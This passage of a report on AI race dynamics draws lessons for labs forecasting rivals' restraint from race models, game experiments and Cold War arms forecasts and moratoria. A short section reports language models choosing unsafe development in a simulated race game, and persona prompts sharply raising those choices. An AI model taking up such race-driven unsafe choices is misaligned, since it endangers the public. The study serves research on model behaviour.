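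| Share of computing power the restrained lab spends on research | Share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of how much it would fall if all three labs showed the same restraint.

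When one lab holds back, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. If one of three labs drops back, the other two have better odds of winning the prize, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But a head start also becomes more valuable to each of them, because the two now share most of the chance of winning. Gan finds that when the step back is small, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. A company that expects its restraint to slow its rivals should therefore estimate how much more the winner would gain than the others.

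In this model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, although the labs would offset part of the gain by raising their research share to 75%. The accord is therefore weak evidence that any signatory will slow down, though it may make them more careful.

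These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan assumed that the prize makes up half of what the labs have at stake, then set the advantage of arriving early at whatever value would make them spend 50% on research. The model can't show that real companies race that hard, because Gan chose the 50% in advance. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of the advantage makes the labs spend 50%.

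The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival's restraint later. Restraint by one company is more likely to spread in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies there can reward it. Gan's 27% is more relevant to a company whose rivals can't see its restraint or have already fixed their plans. Gan's model has no foreign competitors, and Gan warns in *Agreements Have a Clock* that pacing rules in one country can raise the risk to the world.

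### How people and language models play a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

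Unsafe choices exposed the winner to a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. For a player who always chose unsafely, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who did so half the time faced half that risk. Players saw each other's choices and progress after every round.

Players chose unsafely 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. In a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10%, players chose unsafely 64% of the time. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how safely they played.

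The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied each other. If a player's opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that the player would make one in the next round more than doubled, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. The same pattern did not appear among players who had just chosen unsafely. All these patterns are also correlations, because the researchers didn't control who fell behind or what opponents chose.

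Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game and compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafely 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

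Players with similar averages could still behave differently. Pham and colleagues tested which facts about the game best predicted a player's next choice. For people, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight. The figure was similar for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to the human one. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was.

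It is also unclear how well language models follow such a game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. In a separate test on several models, telling a model that it was playing a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Simulating a rival company with a language model could produce very different forecasts, depending on the model and the description of the rival.

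### How far the experiments carry over to companies

In the human experiment, only an unsafe winner could suffer the setback, so players could protect themselves by playing safely. An AI disaster could also harm careful companies and the public. The experiment leaves out this shared danger, which makes joint restraint attractive in the models above. It also told players each other's choices immediately and accurately, and companies rarely have such information about their rivals. Players couldn't talk, sign contracts or appeal to a regulator, and they were playing for a few pounds.

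The tendency to copy an opponent's last move is the finding most likely to carry over, partly because people also do this in many other repeated games. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, so Alder's managers could reasonably assume that an early release will make Birch less willing to wait, but not that it will double the odds of a release. They should also expect Birch to respond to what it thinks Alder is doing, which means Birch can't copy restraint that Alder keeps secret.

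Role-playing exercises include more of what the experiment leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, and they can negotiate, spy on each other and break agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the lead facilitators learned from 43 games. The companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, but they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

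The game is weak evidence of how likely a real race is, since its designers built it to resemble one and to teach players about the dangers. The findings also rest on the facilitators' recollections rather than a count of what players did. The exercise is more useful for showing how restraint can fail after rivals have agreed to it. Even if Birch announces that it will match Alder's delay, Alder's managers should separately estimate how likely Birch is to keep its word when nobody can check.

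## Lessons from forecasts of a rival's warships and missiles

Governments forecast each other's weapons long before AI companies had to forecast each other's models, and historians can now compare many of the government forecasts with what the rival built. Before the First World War, British planners underestimated German shipbuilding and then overestimated it. During the Cold War, American planners first overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build and later underestimated it.

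### Britain and the German fleet, 1906 to 1912

HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, was so much better than earlier battleships that navies began to measure their strength in "dreadnoughts". *Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004) describes how the Liberal government that took office in 1905 cut battleship orders, both to save money and in the hope that Germany would follow its example. The two motives are hard to separate, since a government that wants to spend less has an incentive to believe that its rival will too.

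According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Germany instead passed a new navy law in 1908 that sped up its shipbuilding, and its budget that year paid for four large ships while Britain ordered two.

By early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, believed that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts even faster than its published timetable, which would have given it 13 by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty expected Germany to have 17 by then and thought 21 possible. Britain was due to have 18, though its policy was to have more than the next two naval powers combined.

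Some of the evidence concerned how fast Germany could build warships. In 1906 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that German yards could build nine battleships and three battle cruisers (faster, more lightly armoured ships) in two years and nine months. Heavy guns took longer to make than hulls, but Krupp, which made them, was expanding its works by about five acres a year. In July 1908 the head of naval intelligence concluded that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, compared with the six that the Admiralty had put as Britain's own maximum.

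These reports caused no panic until others suggested that Germany was using this capacity. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper wrote that two shipyards already had orders for battleships from the following year's programme, and the new attaché confirmed it. Trevor Dawson of the arms company Vickers travelled to Danzig for the Admiralty in February 1909. The shipyard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that Krupp was buying about as much nickel, an ingredient of armour, for half a year as the main British arms firms used in a full year.

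The cabinet split. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", but the navy's senior admirals threatened to resign and the government agreed to eight ships. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the government would have cancelled four of them if Germany had agreed to negotiate an end to the race. By May 1910 Britain had begun all eight.

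Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. The forecast of 17 was 70% too high, and even the published timetable overstated the number by three.

Yet Seligmann shows that most of the Admiralty's facts were right. In March 1909 Germany's navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, admitted to parliament that he had promised contracts for two ships months early. He said he had done it to get a better price and that he still expected the ships 36 months after the official contract date. His forecast was good, but British officials didn't believe him because he had previously denied ordering ships early. Their mistake became clear only over the next three years, as neither ship entered service early.

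The Admiralty had assumed that a ship begun early would be finished early, but German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because the navy kept changing designs and partly because its armour supplier, a near-monopoly, delivered late. British visitors had seen the impressive workshops but not the delays. The earlier attaché wrote afterwards that he had told London in August 1908 that the yards were starting early mainly to keep their workers busy in a slump. A letter the head of the navy wrote ten days after meeting him supports his account. So the Admiralty probably had the right explanation before the alarm began.

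An AI company could make the same mistake about a rival's purchase of chips. Even if a report of the purchase is accurate, the rival still has to install the chips, train a model and decide to release it. A forecast that assumes the shortest possible time for each step will usually be too early.

The eight ships were still defensible as a hedge, because Germany could have invaded Britain or starved it if it had won control of the North Sea. But they also threatened Germany. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* describes how German fear of a British attack matched British suspicion of secret German shipbuilding.

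### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, reports that American intelligence agencies judged that December that the Soviet missile effort had extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

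There were already signs that he was exaggerating. A panel of experts had expected the Soviets to fly 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August they had flown 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

In February 1960 the agencies agreed on the forecast in the table below, but the Air Force dissented because it thought the Soviets wanted decisive superiority over the United States. The bottom row gives the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

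| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

When the agencies made this forecast, they had not identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites. According to the declassified text in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they based their estimate on how many missiles the Soviets would need for purposes such as destroying American bombers on the ground, and they assumed that Soviet planners would be cautious in making the same calculation. The low end of their range for mid-1961 corresponded to the output of one missile factory, and the high end to that of two.

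By September 1961, new satellite evidence had caused a "sharp downward revision" in the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers, to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still believed there were about 50. The agencies now thought that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better one.

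The same document contains one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The agencies expected the Soviets to have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and they had 91. The agencies had found several launch complexes under construction, estimated how many others they had missed, and worked out how long each would take to finish, which required much less guessing about what the Soviets wanted.

The missile gap helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960, but it did not determine how many missiles his government built. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the bomber and missile command asked for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the Air Force reduced that to 3,000, and he recommended 1,000. He chose the number by estimating how many weapons the Soviets would have about seven years later and what the United States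 would need to strike back after an attack.

### McNamara's forecasts, and Wohlstetter's count

In October 1964 the agencies wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match American numbers. They reasoned that it couldn't easily afford to, and that its leaders knew the United States would "detect and match or overmatch" any attempt. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1964) records the agencies' forecast of 400 to 700 ICBM launchers for mid-1970. The Air Force forecast 600 to 900. In April 1965 McNamara said publicly that there was no indication the Soviets were seeking a force as large as America's.

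According to the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968), the Soviets had about 900 launchers by October 1968, and the agencies expected them to pass the United States by 1970. The joint forecast had allowed for fewer than 900 even at a date nearly two years later. A later estimate, published by The Black Vault, was 1,527 launchers in October 1972, including 120 that may have been meant for targets in Europe. The United States had stopped at 1,054, so the agencies had wrongly predicted the American response that they thought would deter the Soviets.

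In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested a popular belief that American officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress and compared each with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast's target date.

| Weapon | Number of forecasts | Middle of the range was too high | Top of the range was too high | Middle of the range as a share of the actual number, on average |
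|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

The last column understates the errors, because many of the weapons in each total already existed or were under construction when the secretary made the forecast. If we count only later additions, the Soviets deployed about three times as many ICBMs as the middle of the range, and twice as many submarine-launched missiles. Estimates of missile launchers that the Soviets had already started building were off by only 2% or 3% on average, so the large errors came mainly from predicting what the Soviets would start next.

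Officials repeated much the same view about the same build-up year after year, so the 51 forecasts are not 51 separate tests. But the pattern fits the CIA's own *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, which concludes that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the previous decade, though the 1960s error was a far smaller share of the Soviet force.

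Wohlstetter's critics replied in the same journal, alongside his *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974). Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone said he was attacking a straw man, because no serious analyst thought that officials always overestimated. They also objected that he had counted launchers and left out overestimates. American officials had expected the Soviets to fit missiles with several independently aimed warheads sooner than they did, and China to deploy ICBMs years before it did.

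American forecasts also overestimated Soviet missile defences. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States must plan for defences around major Soviet cities by the early 1970s, but the Soviets built none beyond Moscow. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, recalled a forecast of 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. The Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

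Wohlstetter's figures hold up despite these objections, but they don't show that the United States underestimated the Soviet threat as a whole. Forecasters can underestimate one measure while overestimating another, so a safety plan should specify which measure it depends on. A company might correctly predict when a rival will build an equally capable model and still be wrong about how well the rival will protect it.

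Overestimates also don't always lead to more weapons, as Wohlstetter pointed out. McNamara decided against a large missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviets to have enough missiles to overwhelm it. In the break-even calculation, a more threatening forecast matters only if it changes which choice is better.

### Why the forecasts failed

In both the early and the later missile forecasts, American analysts used American ideas about strategy to work out what the Soviets would want. In 1960 they asked how many missiles it would take to attack the United States. They paid less attention to Europe, where the Soviets put most of their effort. Their 1960 estimate forecast 250 launchers for medium-range missiles in mid-1964. By October 1964 the agencies expected about 760 launchers by mid-1965, including some for a newer missile with a longer range.

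A few years later, many American strategists believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, because that many could destroy the enemy's main cities. Wohlstetter argued that officials attributed the same view to the Soviets, who then had about 200 ICBMs, and so expected them to stop building. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or a change of model, officials and advisers took it as a sign that the build-up was ending.

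Managers at an AI company who fear lawsuits might assume that a rival's managers do too. They can test this by writing down what the rival would do if its managers feared lawsuits and what it would do if they wanted something else, then checking which better fits the rival's past behaviour.

Institutional interests also influenced the forecasts. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA memorandum of May 1961, lists the previous year's forecasts of how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963. The Army and Navy predicted 200, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. The Air Force ran the American ICBMs and competed with the other services for money. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force's high estimate had reached Congress through a leak.

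But even the lowest of those forecasts was more than twice the actual number, 91, and in 1964 the Air Force's high forecast was more accurate than the joint one. If a forecaster stands to gain from a forecast, that is therefore a reason to look for independent evidence, but not enough to reject the forecast. The Admiralty handled this well in 1906, when H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, reported that Krupp was expanding. A senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and the attaché supplied it.

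The third problem was overcorrection. Wohlstetter traced the missile gap to an earlier underestimate, when American officials expected the first Soviet ICBM test later than it came. After the gap proved false, many people concluded that the United States exaggerates threats. A more useful lesson would have been that analysts had guessed the number of launchers without finding any launch sites. A company that wrongly expected a rival to release early should find out which step of its forecast was wrong before trusting the rival more in the next one.

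A forecast can also fail because someone acts on it. Nitze said the United States developed multiple warheads partly to get through the Soviet defences it expected, and that the Soviets then dropped some of those defences because they wouldn't work against so many warheads. American action may also have contributed to the Soviet build-up. The agencies wrote in 1968 that the Soviets had set their goals when American superiority put them at a political and psychological disadvantage.

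Unlike buying insurance, building missiles can increase the danger it is meant to guard against, because a rival may respond by building more. The journalist Joseph Alsop, who coined the phrase "missile gap", compared the two in his reply to Wohlstetter. He wrote that about 30% of intelligence analysts still feared a gap in October 1960, and that doing little was therefore like accepting a 30% chance of national destruction. He argued that a prudent country should pay to avoid such a chance, as a homeowner pays for fire insurance. But the share of analysts who feared a gap was not the probability of destruction.

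Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, proposed that the United States suspend many of its new weapons programmes and continue the suspension only if the Soviets also showed restraint, as his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019). This would have replaced a long-range forecast with a series of short tests, although each test would still have depended on seeing what the Soviets did.

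### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Warships and missile launchers are large, slow to build and easy to define. A German dreadnought took about three years to complete, and a Soviet ICBM launcher took about a year and a half. During that time an attaché could visit the port or a satellite could photograph the site, and the other side could start building in response.

AI developers can move much faster than builders of warships and missiles, so a company that wrongly expects a rival to wait could lose its lead before it discovers the mistake. Satellites also show much less about data centres than about launch sites, and AI has no single unit to count as navies counted dreadnoughts. The American agencies made their best forecasts by counting unfinished launchers, but an AI company has no equally good way to count a rival's unfinished models.

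A rival's AI is easier to assess in one respect, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale, something American officials couldn't do with Soviet missiles.

AI developers also have more rivals to forecast than Britain and the United States did, since each of those countries worried mainly about one other. If a company has four competitors, each 80% likely to hold back, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four hold back is 41%. The decisions probably aren't independent, because each competitor is watching the others, and one early release could make the rest stop waiting.

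## Lessons from moratoria and bans that relied on the other side

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes gave up a weapon or a kind of test and counted on each other to do the same. This was riskier than misjudging a rival's shipbuilding, because a government that does that can at least keep building its own ships while it finds out. Both countries stopped nuclear tests in 1958, and the Soviet Union went without them for almost three years. Both signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. In 1991 both announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union seems to have carried out most of its withdrawals.

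### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 began without a treaty or joint statement. In March the Soviet Union stopped testing but reserved the right to resume if other nuclear powers kept testing, according to Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*. The rest of the sequence comes from Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a US Energy Department history by a scientist who had helped run the American tests. In August President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. He said the suspension might be extended year by year. Khrushchev agreed to the date for the talks but not to the suspension. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and stopped after a test on 3 November, four days after the last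 American one.

The American plan assumed that the Soviets would not test while the talks continued. It also implicitly assumed that the United States would have time to respond if they did.

The nuclear test ban talks stalled over inspections. Distant instruments could pick up an explosion in the atmosphere, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake. The Australian prime minister, Menzies, explained in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that in March 1961 the United States and Britain offered to reduce the number of inspections in each nuclear country from 20 to as few as 12, depending on how many suspicious tremors there were. They also proposed a three-year moratorium on smaller underground tests, instead of the 27 months proposed earlier, which meant taking the Soviets' word about the tests that were hardest to detect.

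On 1 September 1961, after a summer of confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 nuclear tests in 65 days. Fourteen of them exceeded a megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT. The largest, which Ogle's history puts at 63 megatons and other estimates put nearer 50, is the biggest bomb any country has set off. The Soviets justified the series by citing the tests that France had begun in 1960. France was an American ally but had never joined the moratorium, and the two sides had not agreed whether its tests would release them. A conditional commitment should specify whose actions would release the parties from it.

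The moratorium stopped only explosions, so the Soviets could keep designing weapons and preparing tests. At a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official estimated that they had been organising the test series since the spring of 1961, that the heavy build-up in the north had probably begun only in July, and that design work had continued vigorously since 1958. Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought the preparations had taken at least a year, and that some suspected the Soviets had been testing underground all along. An AI company that agreed to pause training could likewise keep buying chips and preparing data, then start a large training run on the day the pause ended.

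The United States, meanwhile, had dismantled most of its test infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. It managed an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but didn't begin a new Pacific series until April 1962, nearly eight months after it. In his foreword to Ogle's history, the physicist John Foster calls the experience technically agonising and very costly.

As forecast, the Soviets refrained from testing for 34 months, with no known test, and neither country spread new fallout during that time. But the assumption that the United States could respond quickly was wrong. Time judged that the country still led in the number and quality of its weapons, though it had lost much of its lead. Much of that loss was avoidable, because the moratorium did not require the United States to dismantle its test sites.

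### What the 1963 treaty left out

President Kennedy said of the Soviets in 1961 that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault". His next attempt at a nuclear test moratorium required much less trust. On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Matthew Bunn writes in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023) that Kennedy's staff had informally consulted the Soviets beforehand. The Soviets paused their own tests without announcing it, and within about six weeks negotiators had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

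The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, nearly all of which the other side could detect from afar. It left underground testing legal, so the negotiators no longer had to agree on inspections. The United States also adopted a policy called Safeguard C, which required it to stay ready to test in the banned environments.

The United States kept the ability to resume atmospheric nuclear tests as a hedge against a Soviet breach of the test ban, but this ability weakened as the years passed without a breach. By 1985, according to Foster, underground testing sustained only a small fraction of the capability needed to resume atmospheric tests. A company with a similar hedge should therefore check periodically that it still works.

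The treaty needed little trust partly because it did not restrain either country much. It ended their atmospheric tests, which benefited public health, but the National Security Archive argues that it helped both develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Some of those tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have broken the treaty. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over the leaks. They could overlook them because the leaks gave neither side a military advantage.

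### The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme. American officials thought the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities. In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty that would have banned research on the weapons and included on-site inspections. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States, and the two countries removed the research ban and the inspections. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, relied on each government to keep its word.

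At the end of 1971, months before the signing ceremony, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

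Outsiders could see very little of the Soviet biological weapons program, because a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look like one that makes vaccines. The best clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and American experts disagreed about whether to believe them. Without a right to inspect, the United States couldn't settle the question. After the Soviet Union collapsed, visiting scientists mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow band downwind of the facility.

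Confirmation came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain, more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

Exposing the programme did not end it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviets as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992 under American pressure and promised to abolish it, but kept the officers who had run it in their posts. Russia agreed that September to open its military sites, but talks on how to do so failed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg submitted testimony to Congress in 2014.

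The American forecast of Soviet behaviour was badly wrong. Yet the United States probably lost little by giving up its own weapons, because they would have added little to its nuclear deterrent whatever the Soviets did. In the notation of the break-even calculation, *d* − *b* was close to zero. Suppose that renouncing the weapons left the United States one point worse off if the Soviets kept theirs, and ten points better off if the Soviets gave theirs up. Renouncing them was then the better choice as long as the chance of Soviet restraint was above about 9%.

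The Soviet programme was more dangerous to other countries than to the United States. According to Leitenberg, Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so their targets would have been China and NATO forces in and around Europe. But American biological weapons would have done little to protect those targets. Keeping the American programme probably wouldn't have prevented the Soviet one either, since the Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one.

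For the United States, trusting the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention was riskier than giving up its own biological weapons. A government that thinks a threat has gone has less reason to stock vaccines, protect its troops or demand inspections. The United States could have given up its weapons and still prepared for a rival that kept them.

The United States also made its restraint harder to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

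Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the convention. But his book with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that the deception may have led the Soviets to expand anthrax production, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). A company that hides or misdescribes its pause could provoke a rival in the same way.

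### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow left the Soviet Union close to collapse, with nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, except for a small force in Europe, and destroy most of them. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and take its strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar measures, which brought weapons back to Russia from the other republics. Matthew Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

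Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals. Bush counted on Soviet leaders to want their weapons back under central control and to be able to bring them there. He had little reason to trust Gorbachev, who had spent the previous year denying the biological weapons programme. But Bush could withdraw the American weapons with little loss of security even if Gorbachev did nothing, because many of them were there to stop the armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that had dissolved in July. If the Soviets withdrew theirs too, that would remove the danger that some of those weapons might be stolen or fall into the hands of a new government.

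Outsiders still can't say exactly how much of the promise Russia kept. Warheads can be stored in guarded bunkers, and the two countries never agreed to count each other's, so a breach could stay hidden for decades. American officials later said that Russia had not completed all of the promised reductions, especially in warheads for its ground forces. The United States hedged by keeping a small force in Europe and, more importantly, its long-range arsenal, which would have deterred an attack whether or not Russia kept some short-range weapons.

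It is also unclear how much of the Soviet response was due to Bush's announcement. Gorbachev's government was short of money and losing control of its territory, so it might have withdrawn many of the weapons anyway. Baglione (1997) argues in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions* that neither the collapse of Soviet power nor domestic politics alone explains the two countries' decisions. But if the collapse contributed at all, the case is weaker evidence of how a strong, confident rival would respond.

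### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published a strategy for starting exchanges of this kind, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, takes a small step, and invites the other to respond in whatever way it likes. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the other side doesn't respond, but takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. Under the rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the steps should also span several fields, such as science, trade, and weapons. If the rival does something hostile, the response should be firm but small enough to leave room for further progress.

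Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two other strategies. In tit-for-tat, a country takes one cooperative step without asking for anything, then takes another only if its rival responds in kind. In conditional reciprocity, a country says what it wants in return and pulls back if it doesn't get it. A country following GRIT might remove 50 warheads from its missiles and say that more removals will follow. A country using conditional reciprocity would offer to remove 100 if its rival did the same.

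Bunn and Holloway conclude from the Cold War record that conditional reciprocity worked best. They also cite statistical studies in which GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single step without a request was too little to overcome the other side's bureaucratic inertia.

The events of 1963 are the most commonly cited evidence for GRIT. Five days after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev ordered that production of strategic bombers stop, and within days the two governments agreed on an emergency communications link. Over the next year both sides announced cuts in military spending and the production of nuclear material. The exchanges ended after Khrushchev lost power in 1964 and the Vietnam War escalated.

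But Kennedy was not simply following Osgood. His offer on testing was conditional, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said decades later that he had only recently heard of GRIT. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the exchange had slowed by the autumn of 1963 partly because it was working too well. The Soviets had begun making their own offers, and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood. A company that invites its rivals to respond should decide in advance how far it will go if they do.

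Moscow twice tried something similar with much less success. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic problems had forced on him, and he abandoned the latest round in 1961. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista used declassified documents to find that the United States did not want a disarmament agreement in 1955, even though the two sides had nearly settled the main terms. If a rival prefers no agreement, a conciliatory step may improve its opinion of the other side without changing its behavior.

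In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times, to 19 months in all, as Osgood would have advised, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) give several reasons why President Reagan refused. Many of his officials remembered the Soviet return to testing in 1961 and were determined not to be deceived again. Reagan also said that the Soviets had finished their tests, so a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. American officials also took the moratorium for a publicity stunt, because Gorbachev announced it a day after writing to Reagan.

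The United States was therefore racing against a rival that was holding back. But better information about Soviet intentions might not have changed the decision to keep testing, since Reagan concluded that the country would have to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's restraint did help revive talks about testing limits, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two older treaties that restricted underground explosions.

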